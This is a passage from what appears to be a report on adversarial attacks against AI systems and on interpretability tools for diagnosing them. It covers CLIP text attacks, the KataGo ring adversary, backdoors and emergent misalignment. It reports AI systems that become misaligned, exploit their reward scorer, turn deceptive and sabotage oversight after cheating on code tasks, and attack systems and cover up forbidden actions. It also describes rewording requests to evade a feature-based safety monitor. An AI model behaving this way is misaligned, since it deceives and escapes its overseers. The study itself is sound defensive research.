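The table shows accuracy on photographs from the 100 classes for five model sizes, from smallest to largest. The last column gives the accuracy with a simpler defence, in which a separate program blurs any text it finds in the picture before CLIP receives the picture.

| Model | Normal, before | Normal, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Attacked, text blurred instead |
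|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| L | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| H | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| G | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| Big-G | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

In model L, misleading words originally lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, and after the repair they lowered it by about seven. Across the five models, the repair closed between 62% and 74% of the gap between normal and attacked pictures. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the printed word covers part of the object. But the word must still have had some influence after the repair, because blurring hides the same area and gave better results than the repair in every model, by almost 11 points in model G.

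The repair also worked on attacks unlike those used to choose the heads. On 1,000 pictures with misleading words on sticky notes, model L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. On another set of 180 such pictures, it rose only from 50.6% to 60.6%, while a rival defence that trains an extra piece of text to go with the labels reached 82.8%. Hufe and colleagues applied the same procedure to a version of CLIP adapted for skin cancer. Misleading words had cut its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads raised it to 81.4%. An army that adapts a public model to its own imagery might therefore be able to use the same procedure, though it would have to search for the heads again.

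The main drawback is that the model reads text less well. In a word-recognition test with a short list of possible answers, model L's accuracy fell from about 66% to 35.5%. This hardly matters for a classifier that only names vehicles, but it would for one that also reads hull numbers or road signs.

On these figures, blurring would be the better defence for most users. It changed accuracy on normal pictures by no more than 0.3 points, and nobody had to understand CLIP to design it. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires extra computing for every picture and doesn't help explain the model. Their method needs no extra computing once the heads are switched off.

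It is unclear how well the repair would work against an opponent who knew about it. The researchers did not test an attack designed to get round it. They considered such an attack infeasible because attackers cannot use gradients to optimise written text, but the KataGo case shows that attackers can also learn by trial and error. The researchers do warn that someone could design pictures that draw more attention from the harmful heads. The repair also protects only the summary token. Many systems that combine vision with language also use the patch tokens, through which the written word can still reach them.

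### Can internal features predict new mistakes?

An engineer who knows which features a network associates with a class should be able to predict that adding one of them to a picture will change the network's label. In a copy-paste test, the engineer pastes part of one ordinary photograph into another and checks whether the classifier gives the predicted wrong label.

Two earlier methods led to tests of this kind. Carter and colleagues' activation atlases (2019) arrange a network's activations as a map of pictures that a person can search for suspicious associations. Mu and Andreas's compositional explanations (2020) describe what a unit responds to as a logical combination of concepts, such as "water but not blue". People designed the tests by hand in both cases, with some trial and error.

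Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, found only nine successful examples in earlier work on classifiers trained on ImageNet, three from the activation atlas and six from two later projects. Mu and Andreas had worked with other networks. The nine examples cannot show how often the predictions held, because the count leaves out failures. Casper and colleagues mention one failure, an attempt to make traffic lights look like flies.

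Their own program automated the search. It first generated artificial patches that pushed a classifier towards a chosen wrong class and recorded the activations they produced. It then searched about 265,000 ordinary images for ones that produced similar activations, discarded any that the classifier already associated with the wrong class, tested the best 300 and kept ten. The program found working patches for all nine of the earlier examples.

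For a broader test, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. The program produced ten patches for each of the 5,000 pairs. The researchers counted a patch as successful if it raised the share of pictures given the predicted wrong label by at least 50 percentage points, wherever in the picture it landed. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) met this standard. The best patch for each pair met it in 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or about 19%.

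These rates look low because the standard is demanding. For comparison, the researchers cut patches from photographs of the wrong class and selected them in the same way. Only 10.4% of those patches succeeded, even though each contained part of the object the classifier was supposed to report.

The predictions were much less reliable for dissimilar classes. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten kinds of traffic-related objects, because a vision system that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could cause an accident. Only one patch in 1,000 met the same standard. A little over half of the patches fooled the classifier on at least one picture, a much weaker result.

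Even the 6.9% overstates how well someone could predict failures from internal features alone. Comparing activations saved a great deal of work by narrowing the search from 265,000 images to 300. But the program then chose its final ten patches by testing those 300 on the same 50 pictures that the researchers used to measure success.

Many of the successful patches were easy for people to describe. Pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. They think others came from the way this network represents things, for example when black and white birds made it output "killer whale". Some sets of patches had no obvious common theme, and others had several, so nobody could tell by looking which one mattered. The researchers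 did not check whether the descriptions held for new pictures, such as other pictures of cats. They suggested using the patches to retrain the network but did not try it.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging early which groups the opponent can capture.

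KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its network estimates the chance of winning and suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. The more steps the search takes per move, the better KataGo plays. With 4,096 steps it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The first version played against KataGo without search and learned to make it pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a fixed rule that barred KataGo from passing when that could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

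They trained another adversary against this corrected version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

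When KataGo played without search, this adversary won all 1,048 games. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games without the passing rule and 95.7% of 1,052 games with it. Even with ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share the weakness.

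### What causes it?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that KataGo misjudges large ring-shaped groups because it may count the same empty points twice. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board, so it had to judge a long group by passing information along the chain of stones step by step. On a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may count it again and conclude that the group is safe. Rings large enough to cause trouble probably arise in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000, so self-play would seldom expose the mistake. In a discussion of the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu pointed out that KataGo solves other problems about capturing groups but fails consistently when a large ring is present.

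Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's activations by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. The same channels differed in a similar way between the ordinary network and one trained on ring positions. This narrows the search considerably, but it is still a correlation. A stronger test would be to alter those channels, as Hufe and colleagues did with CLIP's attention heads, and see whether KataGo then judged the ring correctly.

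*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. The transformer learned entirely from its own games. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it and plays too badly to beat such an opponent by ordinary means.

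Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause, and they now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a flawed way of judging groups because its opponent never exploits the flaw. Their result shows that the weakness can exist without convolution, but it does not rule out that both kinds of network learn the same faulty shortcut and that convolution makes it worse.

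A later experiment fits that possibility but also raises a problem for the self-play explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played the original adversary in 720 games starting from positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of the games and the mixed one 23.9%. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning the stones in the ring.

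So a network can misjudge rings without self-play training. These networks were much smaller than KataGo's, though, and may have lost some games simply because they were weaker at Go. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's defenders had already found that beating the old adversary is weak evidence of robustness.

### What happened when defenders retrained it

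In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a ring as the starting point for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it recovered by using a slightly different ring. Researchers kept finding new variants as the developers added more positions.

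Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough form of adversarial training. For nine rounds, they alternated between improving the adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries when it had a modest amount of search, but lost to new ones. The table gives the results for rings. In every row after the first two, the adversary had trained further against that row's defence.

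| KataGo's defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |

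The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Every defence in the table reduced the losses, but none came close to ending them. The table is not a fair ranking of the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

The new attacks took less computing than the defences. The adversary that won 42% of games against the nine-round version used 26% of the computing that had gone into its opponent. Another, which had started from an early version of the adversary, used less than 5% and won 81% of games when KataGo took 512 search steps per move. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, so combining retraining with more search made some attacks impractical.

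The successful rings differed mainly in size and in the stones inside them. These differences are slight to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all the rings from one explanation. The retrained networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually cover the whole class, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

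They also found a failure unrelated to rings, which no one could have predicted from understanding the ring problem. An adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 search steps by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. More search protected against this attack better than against rings.

By September 2026, KataGo's official training had switched to transformer models. The earlier vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the switch alone to fix the weakness, although results from the mixed network suggest that it might help.

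### Which repairs removed a class of failure?

| Test | CLIP and written words | Copy-paste tests | KataGo and rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the cause | Largely: disabling certain heads weakens the effect | Partly: they reveal associations but not the components responsible | Partly: a few suspect channels and a disputed explanation |
| Predict new failures | Yes, including handwritten words | Sometimes, and mainly between similar classes | Yes for rings in general |
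| Repair it | Mostly, but the model reads less well | Not tried | Only for variants already in the training |
| Bound what remains | No | No | No, beyond the cost of some attacks |

The closest equivalent to monopulse in these cases is the rule about passing, which removed a whole class of failure. The adversary trained against the corrected KataGo would have been rewarded for rediscovering the old trick if it still worked, and the researchers confirmed that none of the adversary's wins relied on it. But the rule is a few lines of ordinary code that people wrote and could reason about, so we can learn little from it about repairing what a network has learned.

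Disabling attention heads in CLIP is the best example of repairing a learned vulnerability. It blocks a route through the network instead of training the network on particular words, which is probably why it also worked for handwriting. It is a less complete repair than monopulse because other routes remain open. Retraining KataGo looks more like the piecemeal fixes that missile designers tried before monopulse.

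The two programs also need different kinds of repair. Engineers can sacrifice some of CLIP's ability to read because it can name most objects without reading. KataGo's defenders cannot simply switch off the part that gets rings wrong, because the program has to judge which groups are safe in order to play. They have to replace the faulty calculation with a correct one, as monopulse did for radar.

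One way to do that is to perform the calculation in ordinary code and give the network the answer. KataGo already receives an input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a "ladder", a long zigzag sequence that earlier Go programs often misread. A similar input for rings might help. But KataGo also receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule against repetition, and the adversary that won by taking two free stones still relied on that rule.

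## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods and survive an adversary?

Blurring the text in a picture protected CLIP better than disabling its attention heads did. Interpretability tools take time and computing power, so engineers need to know what the tools can find or repair that a simpler method cannot. In war, they also need to know whether a tool still works when an opponent tries to mislead it.

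The strongest case for interpretability tools probably comes from language models. Researchers have traced one surprising kind of misbehaviour in these models to a few internal features, and can increase or reduce it by changing those features.

### Persona features

Engineers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. An army might do this with its own manuals and reports. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws led it to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

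In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad advice has the same effect. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it would be harder to spot in a training set.

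To look for the cause, the OpenAI researchers compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features, with 2.1 million features in all. They put 44 test questions to both versions of the model and picked out 1,000 features whose average activity had risen. Then they steered the original model with each of these features. If x is the model's activations at one layer and v is a feature's direction, steering replaces x with

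x + cv

where c sets the strength. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it. The researchers kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest effect of the ten. Steering towards it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. They also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding bad answers. Afterwards, its reasoning sometimes included statements that it was adopting a "bad boy persona".

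This is good causal evidence because changing the feature changes the behaviour in both directions, much as adjusting CLIP's attention heads did. But Wang and colleagues selected the ten features using the same 44 questions they used to measure misalignment, so the effect might be smaller on new questions. They also found the features by inspecting models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before any misaligned training and used random sets of directions of the same size as a control. This makes it more likely that fine-tuning uses something already in the model, and that the features don't just describe the result.

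In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering on four models with public weights. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and weakening them in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search does not show whether removing such stories from the training data would prevent misalignment.

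Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then suppressed the misalignment completely by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. In some tests, these examples were unrelated to the original fault. The repair does not use the persona feature, so an engineer could have done it without sparse autoencoders.

The feature is more useful for detecting the problem. Its average activity separated misaligned models from normal ones, even with only one question, and it sometimes rose before the model's answers showed anything wrong. An army with white-box access could run this check after each round of fine-tuning, but it may not cover every kind of bad training. When the OpenAI team let a model cheat on real programming tasks, for example, the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

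### Can the tools find what cheaper methods miss?

A fair test of a diagnostic tool needs a fault whose cause the examiner already knows. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and several co-authors built such a test by planting 12 backdoors in an image classifier. The triggers were small patches, changes in the style of the picture or ordinary objects. The researchers then checked whether interpretability tools could help people identify the triggers.

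Casper's team tested 16 feature-attribution methods on pictures that already contained the trigger. Someone inspecting a suspect model would not normally have such pictures, but even with this large advantage the methods often failed to identify the trigger. The team also tested seven methods that generate pictures from the network itself, which do not require the user to have seen the trigger. Entrants in a 2024 competition to improve on these results set a new record, but the organisers concluded that it was still difficult to help people diagnose backdoors reliably.

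Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool called a linear probe. A probe takes a layer's activations x and computes

w · x + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. If the result is above zero, the probe reports that the thing it was trained to detect is present. In March 2025 the company's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, in which both tools had to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. The plain probes did better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's features, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

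One possible reason is that an autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a classifier built on its features loses some information that a probe on the original activations can use. But a probe needs labelled examples of the problem, so it can only look for something an engineer already suspects. The comparison shows that autoencoders are a poor way to build a detector for a known problem, though they might still be a good way to discover new ones.

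In a blind exercise, Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a hidden flaw in a language model. One group trained the model to exploit the biases of the automated system that scored its answers, and four other teams investigated it without knowing this. Anthropic later gave the teams one of the 52 unusual behaviours the model had learned and asked for its root cause. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team with only ordinary access to the model's answers failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, the most effective were searching the training data and examining the features of a sparse autoencoder, though keyword searches of the data required knowing what to look for.

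That result supports the tools more strongly than the DeepMind comparison counts against them, at least for diagnosis, because the investigators had to find a cause and not only detect a known behaviour. But searching the data also worked. According to the newsletter, Anthropic had taught the model its flaw through specially written documents, which made the root cause easier to find than if the behaviour had come from more scattered influences.

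*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into sentences. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In a test where automated investigators examined a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

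The training requires only that the second copy can use the descriptions, not that they are true. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. An engineer would have to do the same before relying on a description to explain a failure.

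Researchers sometimes don't need an extra network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a language model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers, and chose them by looking at the text that activates each one. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

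Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and usually judge success by whether the model can still answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap's most relevant result is that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, by a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. A buyer who only asked the questions would have concluded that the repair had worked. Here, examining the neurons helped show how each method lowered the model's scores, which couldn't be determined from the scores alone.

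### Is full understanding still worth pursuing?

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress on test tasks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something more complicated only when these have failed. It accepts curiosity-driven work but advises setting a time limit and then checking the result on a task.

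Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his hopes of complete reverse-engineering by the time of his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The episode summary suggests that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. That may be a reasonable standard for accidents, but it is less reassuring in war, because an opponent would search for whatever the tools miss.

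Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had raised a more fundamental objection in their May 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, and that there may be no explanation of one that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activations rather than its small components. The persona research draws on both approaches. Researchers found the features by breaking activations into millions of parts, but they controlled the model by shifting its activations along a single broad direction, without knowing how the rest of the network produces or uses that direction.

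Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that if researchers judge every tool by whether it beats a simple baseline on some task, the tools they keep will be those that improve the score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

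These arguments support funding research, and an army that has to choose a tool this year can accept them and still use a probe. But a simple method's success on one task is little evidence that it will help with the next failure. Blurring text, for example, protects CLIP only from written words. Engineers who understood why a model fails might be able to protect it against attacks they had not seen, as monopulse did for radar.

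In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives a technical reason for optimism. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped develop the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but now thinks this was mostly a misreading. The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata has since found that no later part of the network uses that combination.

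The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Roughly 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand another 2% to 4%.

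Some neurons that appear to detect unrelated things may have started by detecting one thing and later come to detect others related to it. In one example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is typical, engineers could study a network directly instead of relying on an autoencoder's approximation of it. It would also weaken the theory that adversarial examples exploit superposition, because superposition would be less common than the theory assumes.

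Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. A neuron's label is also only a first step towards diagnosis. For example, the labels for CLIP's units did not show where to block misleading text, and an attacker may be able to activate a readable neuron with an input unrelated to its label.

### What happens when an adversary changes the wording?

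An explanation based on a sparse autoencoder describes the autoencoder's approximation of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied how far an adversary can make that approximation differ from the model. They also examined transcoders, which use a similar list of features to imitate one of the model's internal calculations rather than to reproduce the activations they receive.

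Ladner and Althoff began with a request asking how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment bought online. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" concerned biology or health. A safety monitor could use these features to block the request. They then considered small changes of wording, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and searched the surrounding activations for a point where the four features were weak. At the point they found, all four had dropped out of the top eight, and only three of the original eight remained.

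To measure such changes they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items in both lists together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example, the two lists of eight share three features out of 13 distinct ones, so J is 3/13, or 0.23. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. When both lists have 20 features and share s of them, J equals s / (40 − s). If the lists partly overlap, J is therefore lower than the share of features that survive. For example, if half of the 20 features remain, J is 0.33.

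For the main experiment, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with many meanings in each. They changed the earlier part of the sentence by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the main words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase it. The table gives the overlap between the top 20 features before and after an attack, at the layer where the overlap was smallest. The numbers of surviving features are approximate conversions from this overlap.

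| Model and tool | One synonym: J | Features kept, of 20 | Full rephrasing: J | Features kept, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 8 or 9 | 0.05 | 2 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 16 or 17 | 0.38 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 15 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 12 or 13 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 14 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 11 | 0.12 | 4 |

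The autoencoder for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was the least stable of the nine combinations of model and tool tested. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder kept about three quarters of its top features under the mildest attack. The transcoder was much more stable than the autoencoder in GPT-2 but less stable in Gemma 2 2B.

These figures come from a search over activations, not from tests of actual word swaps. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the permitted rewordings produced, and noted the lowest and highest value of each number in them. These ranges define a box, and a gradient-based search looked through the whole box for the point with the least overlap. Most points in the box probably do not correspond to any real sentence, so an opponent who can only type words might do less damage than the table suggests. But a real opponent would not have to stick to synonyms,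 and the search may have missed worse points inside the box.

A change in the features is also not always the tool's fault. Swapping one synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. If the model's internal state has really changed, a faithful tool ought to report different features. The overlap figures mix the instability of the model with the errors of the tool, so Ladner and Althoff measured the errors separately. For an autoencoder that turns activations x into a reconstruction x′, they looked for the smallest δ such that

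|x_i − x′_i| ≤ δ for every number i and every x in the box

They called the tool faithful if δ is small enough. δ is at least as large as any error an attack finds, so attacks gave them a lower bound. For an upper bound, they used a verifier, a program that works out the range of values each calculation could produce from any point in the box. It always rounds these ranges outwards, so its final figure may be too high but never too low. The true δ lies between the two bounds.

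GPT-2's autoencoder did fairly well near the start of the network, where the verifier certified a typical error below 1 at one layer. That was about as large as the changes the attacks caused in the model's own activations. The certified errors grew in later layers, but so did the errors produced by the attacks, so the verifier's conservative bounds don't fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer. Their verification-aware training keeps the usual penalty for poor reconstruction and adds a penalty on the size of the set of all errors that could occur in the box. The certified bound on the error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which gives an investigator fewer features to read. The retrained autoencoder was slightly worse at reconstructing normal text. Its typical certified error also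 rose from 11 to 30 under the smallest changes they tested, where each activation could move by at most 0.01, but fell from 320 to 95 under changes ten times as large.

The list of features remained fragile. Only two or three of the top 20 were provably retained, a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.08. The proof uses a strict rule that counts a feature as retained only if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value in the box. More features may stay in the top 20 in practice, but nobody can guarantee which ones.

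Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, since their retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely and the model often changes its prediction. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not check whether the features stay stable in a model trained to be robust. If they are right, the army would need both a better tool and a model whose internal state changes less when someone rewords a sentence.

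Unlike the other studies in this section, their work gives a bound that holds for every input in a stated region. So far the bound applies to one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, they would have to link the layers, and the boxes they can handle are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at the sixth layer of GPT-2. A faithful tool can also be incomplete. If it has no feature for a particular danger, an investigator will never see that danger in the list.

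Interpretability tools have problems even without an adversary. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. In another study they cite, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on real networks. Some heat maps had the same weakness. An engineer should therefore treat a sensible label on a feature as a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, and test it by changing the feature.

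### Why Anthropic's researchers changed their aims

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was showing more promise.

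Developers can often notice a problem by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but this method, the simplest of all, is becoming less dependable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, tools that read activations could become more valuable even if they don't improve.

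The team also has failures to investigate, since AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey argues that developers need to find the root causes of these incidents and explain them clearly to the public. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. Answering such a question about one incident takes less work than explaining the whole network, and investigators can check the answer by changing the situation and running the model again.

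Anthropic uses monitors based on these tools in its production systems, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

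## What can be recovered about an attack afterwards?

When a classifier mistakes a tank for a truck in combat, investigators have to consider whether an adversary caused the mistake. The adversary may have altered the picture, in which case investigators would want to know how. Or the adversary may have tampered with the model's training data or weights months earlier. In that case, the only unusual thing in the picture may be a sticker that the model had learned to treat as a signal.

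In July 2020 DARPA announced a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), which covered falsified video and other media as well as attacks on machine learning. According to DARPA's web page *RED*, the programme aims to work out automatically which tools and processes were behind an attack, because these may help identify the adversary. A second phase was to build databases of such tools, according to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020).

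### Recovering the change to a picture

With RED funding, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a network D to turn an attacked picture x′ back into the original. Subtracting the restored picture from the attacked one gives an estimate of what the attacker added:

estimated change = x′ − D(x′)

When a network learned only to match the original's pixels, a classifier gave its restored pictures the same label as the untouched originals in only 42.8% of cases. The attacker's change is so faint that small errors in the restoration can affect the classifier as much as the attack did. Gong and colleagues therefore added a penalty for restored pictures that received the wrong label, and another for estimated changes that failed to reproduce the attacker's result when added to the original picture. The network trained with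 these penalties restored pixels less accurately, but its pictures received the right label twice as often.

| Attack | Original label restored, plain network | Original label restored, improved network | Estimated change reproduces the attack, improved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types used in training | 42.8% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack, not used in training | 84.7% | 94.6% | 88.4% |
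| Feature Attack, not used in training | 82.9% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Attack designed to defeat the method | 33.2% | 36.3% | 57.1% |

The results for AutoAttack and Feature Attack are better than those for the familiar attacks, but the plain network also did much better on them. Those pictures were probably easier to restore, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method handles new attacks in general. With Feature Attack, the estimated change reproduced the attack less often, so an investigator could recover the right label and still have a poor record of what the attacker did.

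The last row matters most in war. When an attacker knew the restoring network and included it in the search for a damaging change, the method recovered the right label only about a third of the time. An army would have to keep its forensic software secret or expect opponents to prepare for it.

### Which attack, and against which model?

*Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to identify the attack method automatically. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) later trained a network to distinguish 17 classes, made up of one attack that adds a visible patch and four others at four strengths each. Given the exact change to each picture, the network identified the attack and its strength correctly 99.4% of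 the time, compared with about 6% from guessing.

Investigators would rarely have the exact change the attacker made. Nicholson and Emanuele estimated it by compressing the attacked picture as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the attacked picture. Compression discards faint detail, so the difference contains much of what the attacker added, mixed with some harmless detail. With this estimate, accuracy was 85%.

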